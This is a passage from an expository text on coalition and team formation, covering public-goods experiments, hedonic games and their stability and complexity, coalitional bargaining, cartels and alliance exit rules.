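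Equal sharing is common despite these losses. Castañeda Álvarez gives co-authors, law partners and fishing crews as examples. The rule is simple and leaves little to argue about. Bartling and von Siemens (2010), in *Equal Sharing Rules in Partnerships*, add that if partners dislike unequal pay, equal sharing gives them the strongest incentive to work.

### Experiments with self-chosen groups

In the group-size experiments described earlier, researchers assigned people to groups. When people choose their own groups, cooperators can seek each other out and exclude free riders, which may make it easier to benefit from a larger group.

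Charness and Yang (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, ran an experiment with "societies" of nine people who began as three groups of three. In each period, everyone received 25 tokens to keep or put into an equally shared group account. The multiplier on contributions rose from 1.32 in a pair to 2.58 in a group of nine, while each member's return per token contributed fell from 0.66 to 0.29. Larger groups could therefore gain more from cooperation, but their members were more tempted to free ride.

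Every three periods, members saw what each person in their group had contributed on average, along with the averages of the other groups. Anyone could then leave, and those who stayed could expel a member by majority vote. Two groups merged if at least 60% of each group's members agreed. An expelled person could join another group later. After 15 periods, the process started again with new groups of three.

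Participants who belonged to a group contributed 91% of their tokens, excluding the periods after the last vote. In fixed groups of three, six or nine with the same multipliers, contributions fell to between 20% and 30% by the end. In 54 of the 56 cases in which societies had been able to rearrange themselves, they had a group of five or more, and in 13 of these the group included all nine people.

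To test whether the growing multiplier was responsible, Charness and Yang ran a version in which it stopped rising at 1.6, the value for a group of four. Participants still contributed 84% of their tokens, but groups of five or more existed in only 17 of 48 cases. Only 43% of groups of four or more stayed intact until the next round, compared with 78% when the multiplier kept rising.

The threat of expulsion probably explains much of this. In a group of nine where everyone contributes, each member earns 64 tokens a period. A member who keeps its tokens earns 82, but if the others expel it and it ends up alone, it earns only 25. A member who free rides for three periods therefore gains 54 tokens, then loses 118 over three periods alone. In a group of four under the capped multiplier, the gain and the loss are both 45, so a selfish member has little reason to contribute. Synergy from size therefore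 supports cooperation even though the return per head falls, as long as members can expel free riders.

Cooperation broke down after the last vote. In the final three periods, the share of people who contributed nothing rose from 20% to 27% and then 46%. Many had evidently cooperated to keep their place. Others seem to have changed their behaviour, since about a third of the participants contributed little at first and nearly everything later. Permanent expulsion would have shut these people out.

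In an earlier experiment, people could leave a group but not expel anyone. *Mobility and Cooperation* (Ehrhart and Keser, 1999) let 90 students, in populations of nine, move between groups over 30 rounds. Moving cost 5 units, half of what each person received per round. As in the later experiment, the multiplier rose with group size while the return per head fell. People contributed 52% on average, and groups averaged 4.6 members.

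Groups with high contributions attracted newcomers, their contributions then fell, and the more cooperative members left to start new groups. Of the 32 people who founded new groups, 21 put all their tokens into the group account while still alone, which earned them nothing extra but probably served to attract other cooperators. Free riders followed them. A similar cycle appears in Axtell's simulation, but here contributions fell because newcomers tended to be free riders, and not only because the group was larger.

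Groups may also want to control how fast they grow. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, studied this with 252 participants in sets of six. In each set, they put the two who contributed most in the first round into one group and the other four into another. The groups played separately for thirteen rounds. The researchers then moved the four into the pair's group, either all at once or one at a time. Members saw only group averages, so they could not tell who was free riding, and they could not expel anyone.

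After all four had joined, people contributed 5.7 of their 20 units if the group had grown at once and 9.7 if it had grown slowly. Slow growth also left the original pair better off than before, while fast growth left them slightly worse off. Part of the difference appeared before anyone had moved, because the original pair contributed less as soon as they learned that four newcomers would arrive together. This suggests that both expectations about the newcomers and the newcomers' behaviour mattered.

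In a third version, the members voted on how many people to admit. Only 3 of 14 groups grew to six, and the average final size was 4.3. Groups of three contributed 15.4 units on average and groups of six only 2.8, but the groups that stayed small had also been more cooperative before the vote, so size does not fully explain the difference. People who had recently joined voted for growth 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the original members.

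The voting groups protected cooperation by being cautious, but they gave up much of the gain from size. Average earnings over all six people were about the same as after fast growth and lower than after slow growth. The voting groups resemble the trio that refuses a fourth agent, except that a larger group would have earned more if its members had kept contributing.

Control over entry is more clearly useful when crowding harms a group beyond a certain size. In *Coming and going*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009) found that restricting entry led to higher contributions at a given group size and brought groups closer to the best size.

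Who one's partners are may matter more than being able to choose them. Guido, Romaniuc and Putterman (2025) found that groups of cooperative people who had chosen each other did no better than similar groups that the experimenters had put together. If partner choice does matter less, an organiser who knows who the cooperators are could form groups that do as well as those formed by a vote.

People can also agree to share costs differently. In *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, group members first chose whether to join a partnership that splits its members' contribution costs equally, then decided how much to contribute. If each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every group member and three partners share the costs, a partner bears only a third of the cost of each unit they contribute, so they gain by contributing. In theory, partners should contribute as much as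 they can and outsiders as little as possible. Hardly anyone in the experiment behaved this way, but people were keen to join.

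## Stable teams when agents choose their partners

Under equal sharing, an agent knows what it will get in every team it could join, so the agents only have to settle who works with whom. Game theorists call this a hedonic game. Each agent cares only about which team it is in, and it ranks all the teams it could belong to, including working alone. Members cannot pay each other to join or stay. Hedonic games leave out consumption, which was part of the original model in *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), where people care about both what they consume and which group they belong to.

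The ranking can reflect money, friendship or anything else. In the running example, each agent ranks teams by size, preferring a trio (20), then the full team (19), then a pair (15), then working alone (10).

### Nash, individual and core stability

A division into teams is stable if nobody can gain by changing it. Definitions of stability differ in who may move and whose consent the movers need. Much of the literature on moves by a single agent builds on *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002).

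- A division is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another team or work alone, even if it could join a team against the members' wishes.
- It is individually stable if no agent would rather work alone or move to a team whose members would accept it, meaning that none of them would be worse off.
- It is core-stable if no group of agents could form a new team in which every one of them would be better off.

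Every Nash-stable division is also individually stable, because no agent in it wants to move, whether or not another team would accept it. Core stability is a separate condition, as the running example shows.

| Division | Nash-stable? | Individually stable? | Core-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents alone | No | No | No |
| One pair, two alone | No | No | No |
| Two pairs | No | No | No |
| A trio, one alone | No | Yes | Yes |
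| All four together | Yes | Yes | No |

When all four work together, an agent that leaves by itself drops from 19 to 10, so no agent leaves alone. Three agents who leave together get 20 each. They would then refuse the fourth agent, though it would want to join them, and no other team would give any of the three more than 20. The other divisions fail every test, because some agent can always join another agent or a pair and leave itself and its new partners better off.

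None of the five divisions is both Nash-stable and core-stable. In the convex variant, where the full team produces 100, each agent gets 25 in the full team and less in any smaller team. The full team then passes all the stability tests, and no other division passes any of them.

### Games with no stable division

Some games have no Nash-stable division. Suppose A wants to work with B, but B wants to work alone. If they are apart, A joins B, and if they are together, B leaves. Staying apart is still individually stable, because B would refuse A.

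Letting agents refuse newcomers does not produce stability when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A would most like to work with B, B with C, and C with A. Each would accept its other possible partner rather than work alone, and would rather work alone than in a group of three. If A and B form a pair, B leaves A for C, who prefers B to working alone. Then C leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B, which restores the first pair. Every newcomer is welcome, so no division is individually stable. No division is core-stable either, since some pair can always do better by leaving.

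### Preferences that guarantee a stable division

Circles of this kind cannot arise if all the members of a team value it equally, as they do when they share its payoff equally. Under equal sharing, the earlier method for predicting partnerships, which forms the best team first and repeats with the remaining agents, always produces a core-stable division.

With such a shared ranking, moves also come to an end when agents move one at a time and only into teams that accept them. The mover gets a higher payoff than before, and its new partners get at least what they had. Only the agents it leaves behind can lose, and their payoff was already below the mover's new one. Each move therefore raises the number of agents at or above that new payoff without reducing the number at any higher level, which cannot continue forever with a finite number of agents and teams.

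*Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi, 2001) shows that stable teams exist even without a shared ranking, as long as every set of agents contains a team that all the team's members prefer to any other team within the set. Such a team can form first, and its members will never want to leave.

Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that a Nash-stable division always exists when preferences are additively separable and symmetric. Preferences are additively separable if each agent a puts a value vₐ(b), which can be negative, on every other agent b, and its utility in a team is the sum of its values for the other members. Working alone therefore gives zero. Preferences are symmetric if any two agents put the same value on each other.

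Suppose an agent raises its utility by g when it moves from one team to another. This gain is the sum of its values for its new partners minus the sum of its values for its old ones. Because values are symmetric, the new partners together gain the first sum and the old partners together lose the second. The other agents' total utility therefore also rises by g, and total welfare rises by 2g. There are only finitely many ways to divide the agents into teams, so such moves must stop, and they can stop only at a Nash-stable division.

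For example, suppose A and B value each other at 3, B and C value each other at 2, and A and C value each other at 0. If B leaves C for A, B gains 1, A gains 3 and C loses 2. The total value rises by 2, but C had no say in the move.

The convex variant of the running example fits this model. An agent gets 10, 15, 20 or 25 in a team of one, two, three or four, so each partner adds 5 to its payoff. The original example does not fit, because a third member raises the others' payoffs but a fourth lowers them. Additive preferences cannot describe this kind of crowding among identical agents, because a partner's value is the same whatever the size of the team.

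Even where moves by single agents always come to an end, they can end before the agents reach the best teams. Suppose A and B value each other at 3, as do C and D, and every other pair has a value of 1. In these two pairs, each agent has a utility of 3. An agent that moved to the other pair would have only 2, so nobody moves. Each would have 5 if all four worked together, but they can reach that team only if a pair moves together.

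### Choosing the pay rule to make teams settle

The designer of a pay rule can make payoffs symmetric. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) applies this to federated learning, in which organisations train an AI model together while each keeps its own data. If both members of every pair receive the same amount for working together, every sequence of improving moves ends at a Nash-stable division. That division may not have the highest total payoff.

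In the running example, an organiser could pay each agent 10 plus 3 for every partner. Each agent then receives 10, 13, 16 or 19 in a team of one, two, three or four, and the full team's product of 76 exactly covers its members' pay. Every agent now prefers the full team, which becomes stable in all three senses.

The organiser does this by keeping 12 of the 60 that a trio produces. As in Holmström's remedy for free riding, the product has to go to an outsider when the team is not the intended one. The scheme fails if three agents can leave the organiser and share the whole 60.

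### Sums and averages

An agent with additive preferences welcomes anyone it likes even slightly. In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's utility is the sum of its values for its teammates divided by the team's size, counting itself. Suppose A values B at 6 and C at 2. With additive preferences, A gets 6 from a pair with B and 8 from a trio. With fractional preferences, it gets 6/2 = 3 from the pair and 8/3 ≈ 2.7 from the trio, so it prefers the pair. A modified version divides by the number of other members, which gives 6 for the pair and 4 for the trio.

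Symmetric values help less when payoffs are averaged over the team, because a newcomer dilutes what the existing members get from each other. Suppose A and B value each other at 10, and each has a mutual value of 1 with C. As a pair, A and B get 5 each. If C joins, it gains 0.67 while A and B fall to 3.67 each. The total drops from 10 to 8, so it is no longer true that every improving move raises total welfare.

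### How hard it is to find a stable division

With twenty agents, each agent would have to rank 524,288 possible teams. Under additive or fractional preferences, it only has to give a value to each of the other nineteen agents. Large games are then easy to write down but can still be hard to solve.

Twenty agents can split into teams in more than 50 trillion ways. Checking whether a given division is Nash-stable is quick, since there are at most about 400 single moves to consider. Finding a stable division, or showing that there is none, is much harder. *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games* (Gilboa, 2026) summarises known results that deciding whether a Nash-stable or an individually stable division exists is NP-complete in both additive and fractional games.

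Core stability is harder still. Checking a single division may require considering every group that could break away, and twenty agents can form more than a million groups. Deciding whether a core-stable division exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which covers questions of the form "is there a division such that no group objects?" Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class would remain hard even for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

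Stable teams may be easier to find in typical games than in the worst ones. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that additive games with random values have individually stable divisions, which an algorithm can find quickly, but usually have no Nash-stable ones. Letting members refuse newcomers therefore makes a large difference to whether stable teams exist in these games.

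### Whether single moves settle down

Agents who join and leave one at a time start from some division and move whenever they see something better, without searching through all the divisions. Where they end up therefore depends on whose consent they need to move. Suppose the four agents of the running example start alone.

| Consent that a mover needs | Where the agents end up | Total product |
|---|---|---|
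| Nobody's | All four together | 76 |
| The new team's | A trio and one alone | 70 |
| Both the old and the new team's | A trio and one alone, or two pairs | 70 or 60 |

If agents can switch teams without consent, they move into larger teams until the fourth joins the trio. If the new team can refuse, the trio keeps the fourth out. If the old team can also refuse to let a member leave, the agents may get stuck in two pairs, because an agent that joined the other pair would leave its partner with 10 instead of 15, so the partner would refuse. This can happen even in the convex variant.

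Free entry gives the highest total here only because everyone works. If working costs 6, as in the earlier example of free riding, the newcomer joins but does not work, and the total after costs falls from 46 to 42. No worker will leave alone, since it would keep only 4 instead of 9, so agents moving one at a time end up with a lower total than before the newcomer joined.

When agents differ, it can be computationally hard to tell whether their moves between teams will ever end. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) studies additive, fractional and modified fractional games under a wide range of consent rules, including majority votes in the old team, the new team or both. Unless a move needs the unanimous consent of everyone it affects, it is NP-hard to decide whether the agents can reach a stable division from a given start, and coNP-hard to decide whether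 they must reach one whatever order they move in.

The proof starts from a small game in which the agents' moves repeat in a cycle. Zech and Bullinger add agents whose possible moves encode a difficult puzzle, and these agents can stop the cycle only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could predict whether the moves will stop could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. The method applies to any reasonable consent rule that allows such a cycle, so an organiser cannot expect to avoid the problem by changing the majority that a newcomer needs.

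Requiring unanimous consent from both teams does guarantee that the moves eventually stop, because the mover gains and nobody else in either team loses, so every move raises total welfare. If the agents start alone, none of them ever becomes worse off than it began. Zech and Bullinger also show that the agents could reach any outcome that arises this way with at most one move each, since every final team contains exactly one agent that never moved, and the others could have joined it directly.

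But the agents do not know that route, and if they take whatever acceptable move comes up, the number of moves they need may grow exponentially with the size of the game. The very long sequences require some agents to value others that are indifferent to them. When few agents have such one-sided preferences, an algorithm can find a short enough sequence.

Agents can also keep switching groups forever in games that have a stable division. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (de la Haye, Soheil and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who each have a position on a line and want partners close to their own. For example, marathon runners may want to train with others of similar pace when there are only enough coaches for a few groups. If runners care about the average difference in pace, a stable division always exists in which each group covers an unbroken range of paces. But runners who keep switching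 to a better group may never reach it, even with only two groups.

A stable grouping can also be a poor one. De la Haye and colleagues show that there is no limit to how many times worse the worst stable grouping can be than the best possible one. A coach may do better by sorting the runners by pace than by letting them switch groups until they stop.

### Limits on team size

Many real teams have a minimum or maximum size. Bullinger and colleagues give the example of students in coursework groups, which should be neither too small nor too large. Such limits can make it impossible to place every agent in a team. For example, eight agents cannot be split into teams of five to seven.

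A maximum team size can help or harm stability. If the running example allows teams of at most three, the fourth agent cannot join the trio, so the division into the trio and the lone agent becomes Nash-stable as well as core-stable. The limit lowers the group's total product by 6.

In other games, a maximum team size removes the only stable division. Suppose A cares only about being with B, B only about being with C, and C only about being with A. If all three can work together, each has what it wants. If teams can have at most two members, A and B may form a pair, but B then leaves for C, C leaves for A, and A leaves for B. Bullinger and colleagues use larger rings of this kind to show that, for any minimum size of at least two and any larger maximum, some games have no individually stable division.

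A minimum team size raises the question of whether an agent may leave if its old team would then be too small. Suppose teams must have two or three members. One popular agent and each of three fans value each other at 1, and the fans are indifferent to one another. These four agents can only be divided into two pairs. A fan who is not paired with the popular agent gains by joining the other pair, and nobody objects, but its old partner is left alone. If such moves are allowed, every permitted division is unstable, even when moves need unanimous consent.

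If the rules forbid such departures, the earlier proof for symmetric additive games works again. Each permitted move raises welfare, so a Nash-stable division exists whenever the agents can be split into teams of the right size. An organiser who wants stable groups should therefore let a member leave only if the remaining group is still large enough.

Bullinger and colleagues prove that, without symmetry, deciding whether a Nash-stable or individually stable division exists is NP-complete for any fixed maximum team size, even when teams are at most pairs. They also give a fast algorithm for finding a division in which no agent can leave its team with unanimous consent. While developing it, they found a mistake in an older algorithm for the same problem without size limits. The older algorithm let an agent choose a team without considering who else might join later.

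### Choosing a division by welfare or by vote

An organiser may instead pick a division and ask the agents to accept it. In symmetric additive games, the division with the highest total utility is Nash-stable, since any move that benefited the agent making it would also raise the total. But this division may leave some agents with nothing.

Pagano and Schlenga (2026), in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, study a fairer target, Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the agents' utilities. It is not directly related to Nash stability. It is zero if any agent has zero utility, so a division that leaves someone out scores badly. If each agent's utility is its gain over working alone, Nash welfare in the running example is 9 for the full team, 5 for two pairs, and 0 for a trio plus a lone agent.

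Pagano and Schlenga prove that in a symmetric additive game, any division with positive Nash welfare is stable if an agent needs its team's consent to leave. Positive Nash welfare requires every agent to have positive utility, so each agent must put a positive value on at least one teammate. By symmetry, that teammate also puts a positive value on the agent and will not consent to its leaving.

This protection fails if agents can leave without their old partners' consent. Suppose A, B and C are friends with each other, D is friends only with B, and enemies cannot stand being together. Pairing A with C and B with D gives the highest Nash welfare. But B would rather join A and C, who would welcome B, leaving D alone. Finding the teams with the highest Nash welfare is also NP-hard when teams can have three or more members, though it is easy for pairs.

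The agents could also vote on whole divisions. A division is popular if no other division would beat it in a majority vote, and strongly popular if it would beat every other division. In the running example, a division into a trio and a lone agent would beat the full team by three votes to one, although the full team produces more. It would only tie with a division that has a different trio, so no division is strongly popular.

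Gilboa shows that deciding whether a strongly popular division exists is as hard as finding a candidate who beats every rival in an election with too many candidates to list. The problem becomes easy in additive games where no agent dislikes another. Every agent gets its highest utility in the full team, so nobody would vote against it. If chains of positive values connect all the agents, any split separates someone from a partner it values, and that agent votes for the full team. Otherwise, the unconnected groups can separate without anyone losing, and the vote is a tie.

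Agents can still change teams after a vote. In the running example, the lone agent wants to join the trio, so the result of the vote holds only if the trio can refuse.

### When other teams matter

Hedonic games, like the coalition value v(S), assume that a team is unaffected by how outsiders organise themselves. This greatly simplifies the theory, because a group considering leaving can work out what it would get without predicting what the others will do. The proof for symmetric games relies on the same assumption, because it counts changes in utility only in the team an agent leaves and the team it joins.

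Competition between teams can change which divisions are stable. Suppose the lone agent in the running example takes some of the trio's business, so the trio earns 54 instead of 60. Each member then gets 18, less than the 19 they would get in the full team of four. The three no longer want to leave, and the full team becomes core-stable as well as Nash-stable. Whether the three stay depends on how much competition they expect from the agent they would leave behind.

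## Bargaining over teams and effects on outsiders

When members can divide their product as they like, the running example has an empty core, meaning that under any division some group of agents could do better on its own. The agents will presumably still form some team, and to predict which one, economists model the negotiation itself, including who makes offers and what happens when somebody refuses.

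### Offers and refusals

*A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) models team formation as a series of offers. One agent proposes a team that includes itself and a division of that team's value. The other members respond in turn. If they all accept, the team leaves permanently with its payoffs, and the remaining agents carry on bargaining. If one refuses, a round passes and that agent makes the next proposal. A payoff one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff now, and δ is close to 1 for patient agents.

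Let x be what a proposer can get. An agent that refuses an offer will be the proposer one round later, so it accepts only if it receives at least δx now. When the agents are identical, a proposer that forms a team of s members keeps v(s) − (s − 1)δx. For the best choice of s this must equal x, which gives

x = v(s) / (1 + δ(s − 1)).

As δ approaches 1, x approaches v(s)/s, so a patient proposer chooses the team with the highest value per head. In the running example with δ = 0.99, the proposer forms a trio, keeps 20.13 and gives its partners 19.93 each. Including the fourth agent would add 16 to the product but require giving away another 19.93, so the proposer leaves that agent out.

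*Binding Agreements II* (Ray, 2006) proves the general result for games in which merging always adds value. When agents are patient, the full team forms regardless of who makes the first offer if and only if no smaller coalition has a higher value per head. The condition is necessary because, if every proposer chose the full team, all agents would have the same bargaining position and get about v(N)/n each. Members of a coalition with a higher value per head would then gain by proposing that coalition instead. The convex variant of the running example meets this condition, and each agent gets about 25.

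For identical agents, this is also the condition for a non-empty core, but when agents differ it is stricter. Ray's example of an employer with two possible employees resembles the earlier case of a reviewer and two coders. Suppose the reviewer and one coder produce 60, and adding the second coder raises this to 70. The core is not empty, since it contains the division that gives the reviewer 60 and each coder 5. But a patient reviewer hires only one coder and splits the 60 about equally, because the second coder would add 10 and have to be given about 30.

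The hired coder does well here, even though its idle rival would work for less, because a coder that refuses an offer makes the next one itself, before the rival can step in. The division would differ under other bargaining rules. In the parliament example, any two of the three larger parties can share the $1 billion. If the party that refuses an offer makes the next one, two partners split the money about equally. If the next proposer is chosen at random, a party that refuses can expect only a third of the money, so the proposer keeps about two-thirds.

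Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, choose a division without needing an order of offers. Among divisions in the core, where no coalition receives less than it could get by leaving, they choose the one that maximises the product of the members' gains over what each could get alone. In the ice cream example, an equal split would give the highest product, but it is not in the core. The core division with the highest product is (250, 375, 375), which is also the Shapley value.

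### Why free bargaining can waste value

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach an outcome that wastes nothing. The trio in the running example wastes 6, although the agents know everything relevant and can sign any contract. Ray explains that a proposer compares what a new member adds with what it must pay that member, which reflects the member's power to refuse. If only one agent could make offers, it would keep the whole surplus and so choose the team with the largest surplus.

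Ray and Vohra describe an intermediate case. A randomly chosen "ringleader" picks a team, shares a fixed fraction of the product equally among all members, including itself, and keeps the rest. In the running example, if the ringleader must share 90%, it gets 24.7 from the full team and 24 from a trio, so it picks the full team. It switches to the trio only if it must share more than about 94%. A small extra share for the ringleader is therefore enough to avoid the waste, but at 90% the other three members get 17.1 each instead of 19.

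Impatience can also lead a proposer to include everyone, because it weakens the other agents' threat to refuse an offer. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, the proposer keeps 30.4 by including everyone and 29.6 by forming a trio.

Chatterjee and colleagues also find that agents may delay on purpose. In an example from Ray's notes, any two of B, C and D produce 100 together, A produces 50 with any one of them, and no other team produces anything. If A wants a partner immediately, it must offer about 50, which leaves it nothing. A does better by making an offer that the others will refuse, waiting until two of them pair up, and sharing the 50 with the one who remains. Ray regards this delay as partly an artefact of the rules, since A would pass if the rules allowed it.

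### When a team's value depends on the other teams

So far a team's value has depended only on its members. A partition function instead assigns each team S a value v(S, π), where π is the whole coalition structure, so the same team can be worth more or less depending on how the outsiders organise themselves.

A cartel is the standard example. Suppose three firms sell the same product, each choosing how much to sell given what the others sell. In suitable units, each of k independent sellers earns a profit of 1/(k + 1)². A cartel acts as a single seller and splits its profit equally among its members.

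| Arrangement | Independent sellers | Profit per firm | The same, multiplied by 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in a cartel | 1 | 1/12 | 12 |
| A pair and an outsider | 2 | 1/18 in the pair, 1/9 outside | 8 and 16 |
| All apart | 3 | 1/16 | 9 |

A firm on its own earns 16 or 9, depending on what the other two do, so it has to predict their reaction before it leaves the cartel. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the other two would do the firm as much harm as they could. They could flood the market and leave it with nothing, so on this view the firm should accept any share of the cartel's profit, however small. Ray and Vohra (1999) call this conclusion absurd in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, since the other two have no reason to ruin themselves.

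If one member leaves the cartel, the other two will also separate, because each earns 8 in the pair and would earn 9 alone. The leaver's profit would fall from 12 to 9, so the cartel holds. It would be equally wrong to assume that the other two stay together, since the leaver would then earn 16 and gain by leaving.

### Farsighted stability

Farsighted agents compare their current payoff with the one they expect after all the reactions to a move. Ray and Vohra define a farsighted objection as a chain of moves in which every group that moves prefers the final outcome to the one it moves away from. A set of outcomes is a farsighted stable set if no outcome in it has a farsighted objection that ends at another outcome in the set, and every outcome outside it has one that ends in the set.

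If the three firms can only split up and never regroup, the set is easy to find by working backwards. The outcome in which all three are apart belongs to the set because nobody can change it. The pair does not belong, because either member prefers to leave. The full cartel does belong, because if it breaks up, the only stable outcome is all three apart, which is worse for everyone.

A weakness of the definition is that it lets the first mover hope for a favourable reaction. Suppose A has a safe payoff of 1 and can give it up to let B choose between two outcomes. One pays both of them 10, and the other pays B 20 and A nothing. B will pick the second, so A should keep the safe payoff. But the chain that ends at 10 each counts as a farsighted objection, because both agents gain from it.

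Michael Chwe's "largest consistent set" is more cautious, keeping an outcome if every move away from it might end badly for someone who made the move. This gives the right answer in the example, but it would also keep A from moving if B's favourite outcome were the one that gave A 10. Ray and Vohra conclude that a theory needs to specify who can move at each point and assume that each mover chooses what is best for itself.

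### Proposals when outsiders matter

The economist Francis Bloch modelled team formation with the same kind of offers and refusals, but a fixed rule divides each team's value. Teams are again permanent.

Ray and Vohra let the agents bargain over how to divide each team's value as well as over which teams form. A team's value depends on which other teams form, so each proposal must specify a division for every coalition structure that might result. If the agents are identical and patient, and no proposer makes an offer that others will refuse, each team's members end up with nearly equal shares. Bloch assumes equal sharing, whereas here it results from the bargaining. Each proposer works out what the remaining agents would do after each possible team leaves, and picks the team size with the highest value per member in the final structure.

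With up to four sellers, this produces a full cartel. With five or more, at least one seller stays out and the rest form a single cartel. Six sellers in a full cartel would earn 6 each, in the units of the last column of the table. If one announces that it will stay out, the other five earn 3.2 each as a cartel and 2.9 each if they all split up, so they form the cartel. The outsider earns 16, so the first proposer chooses to stay out, and the sellers' total profit is 32 instead of 36.

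The waste counts only the sellers' losses. Customers are better off when the cartel is incomplete, because two competing sellers charge less than a single seller would.

Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, get a similar result without proposals. All the agents start in one negotiating room, and groups can leave permanently for rooms of their own. Agents in the same room cooperate, and the rooms compete. With five to eight sellers the outcome is inefficient, but an efficient outcome exists for the other sizes up to nine. A cartel of all the sellers survives if the smaller arrangements that a breakaway group could hope for would also fall apart, which depends on the exact number of sellers.

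### Teams that help outsiders

A cartel raises the price for sellers who have not joined it. Climate agreements and other public goods also help outsiders, so each agent may hold out in the hope that the others will go ahead without it. Ray and Vohra give an example with three agents.

| Arrangement | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three together | 12 each |
| A pair and an outsider | 7 each in the pair, 16 outside |
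| All apart | 6 each |

This resembles the cartel, except that the pair prefers to stay together, since each member gets 7 and would get 6 if they split. An agent that stays out can therefore count on getting 16. If agreements are permanent, one agent stays out and the total is 30 instead of 36. Rules that make members work would not help, because the outsider free rides by refusing to join.

Ray and Vohra show that such waste can occur with three or more agents, even if they have full information and contracts are binding. It cannot occur with only two, because if one agent leaves, no team remains to carry on without it.

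The need to pay partners and the effect on outsiders are separate causes of waste. To isolate the effect on outsiders, Ray and Vohra give an example with six agents in which each ringleader keeps its team's whole product. Two trios would produce 4 each. But if the first ringleader forms a trio, the next will form a pair, because a pair would then produce 5, and the trio's product will fall to 2. The first ringleader therefore forms a pair, the next does the same, and each pair produces 3. The two agents left alone produce 0.5 each, so the total is 7 instead of 8.

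### Agreements that can change

If members can change an agreement by unanimous consent, a small team can be a step towards a larger one. In the running example, the trio forms first and guarantees each member 20. It can then admit the fourth agent and share out the extra 6, for instance by giving each original member 21.5 and the newcomer 11.5. An unequal division like this failed earlier because the fourth agent could tempt two of the others away, but now those two cannot leave without the third member's consent.

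Ray and Vohra report that when outsiders have no effect on a team's value, bargaining of this kind eventually reaches an efficient outcome under mild conditions. Reaching it takes time, and the agents lose some value while the smaller team lasts. The agent that joins late also gets less than the others although it contributes just as much, so each agent has a reason to join the first team.

Renegotiation can also solve the public-good example. The pair can dissolve and accept 6 each for a while, so that all three can start again and agree on 12 each. Or it can bring the outsider back by offering it more than 16, since the full team's total of 36 is enough for this. If agents expect the pair to make such an offer, each wants to be the first to leave.

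Agreements that expire are less reliable. Suppose each lasts one period. An agent that leaves the full team gets 16, then 6 when the pair breaks up, and then 12 again when all three reunite. It gets 22 in total over the two periods before the team reunites, compared with 24 if it had stayed. If the outsider's payoff is 19 instead of 16, leaving brings 25, and patient agents never settle. They cycle from the full team to a pair and an outsider, then to all three apart, and back, averaging 9.67 each per period instead of 12.

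Agents can get stuck in an inefficient team even when they can renegotiate their agreements. In Ray and Vohra's "failed partnership", A and B get 5 each as partners while C gets nothing. If the partnership dissolved, all three could work alone and get 6 each. But B and C could then form a pair, which would give them 10 each and leave A with nothing. A foresees this and refuses to release B. B could solve the problem by promising not to join C, much as a no-compete clause lets a firm part with an executive without helping a rival. B and C could also pay A for its consent, since they would gain far more than A would lose.

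Such payments can encourage inefficient teams. Suppose each of three agents earns 6 alone, while any pair earns only 5 each and leaves the third with nothing. Nobody would form a pair without payments between teams, but when payments are possible, two agents may do so to make the third pay them to separate. Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel proved that in this kind of game the agents never settle in the efficient arrangement, because after each payment some of them can form a pair again.

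These traps cannot arise if the full team can match what every agent gets under any other arrangement. The failed partnership does not meet this condition because the three agents cannot work together. If they could, A would belong to the full team, and B and C could not pair up without A's consent.

### Teams that harm outsiders

*Contractually Stable Alliances* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2014) studies a model by Bloch in which firms in an alliance pool their knowledge, and each member's costs fall as the alliance grows. The firms still compete for customers, so a larger alliance takes business from outsiders. In the 1990s, five makers of GSM mobile phone equipment, including Ericsson and Nokia, shared patents with each other but not with their rivals. Together they held 85% of the market in 1996.

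For eight firms, the payoffs are as follows. They are an index that rises with each firm's profit.

| Sizes of the two alliances | Payoff in the larger | Payoff in the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and none | 50 | – |
| 7 and 1 | 55 | 1 |
| 6 and 2 | 56 | 20 |
| 5 and 3 | 53 | 35 |
| 4 and 4 | 46 | 46 |

Here outsiders want to join. If anyone may join, a firm in the alliance of two moves to the larger one and raises its payoff from 20 to 55. The last firm then follows, because it would get only 1 by staying out. The alliance of all eight is the only equilibrium. If members can refuse newcomers, the large alliance stops growing before it includes every firm. In Bloch's sequential game it includes about three-quarters of the industry, or six of the eight firms. Compared with the full alliance, each of the six gets 6 more and each of the two outsiders gets 30 less.

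The trio in the running example refuses a newcomer only to protect its value per head, whereas the six firms exclude the others partly to keep their competitors weaker. A high value per head is therefore poor evidence that a team is productive if part of that value comes from weakening outsiders. Total sales are highest when all the firms are in the alliance, so customers also lose from the exclusion.

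### Exit rules

Alliance contracts usually say how a member can leave. Mauleon and colleagues compare three common rules. To leave, a firm may need the consent of all its partners, need their consent but be able to buy it, or need the consent of only a majority. They ask which alliances would survive under each rule if a firm also needs the consent of its new partners to join an alliance.

Unanimous consent keeps the full alliance together, because any split makes at least one firm worse off, and that firm can veto it. But it also preserves the less efficient splits into 7 and 1, 6 and 2, and 5 and 3. If firms can compensate one another, the split into 5 and 3 is no longer stable. Two of the three firms in the smaller alliance can join the five, which raises each one's payoff from 35 to 55. Their joint gain of 40 is more than enough to compensate the partner they leave behind, whose payoff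 falls from 35 to 1.

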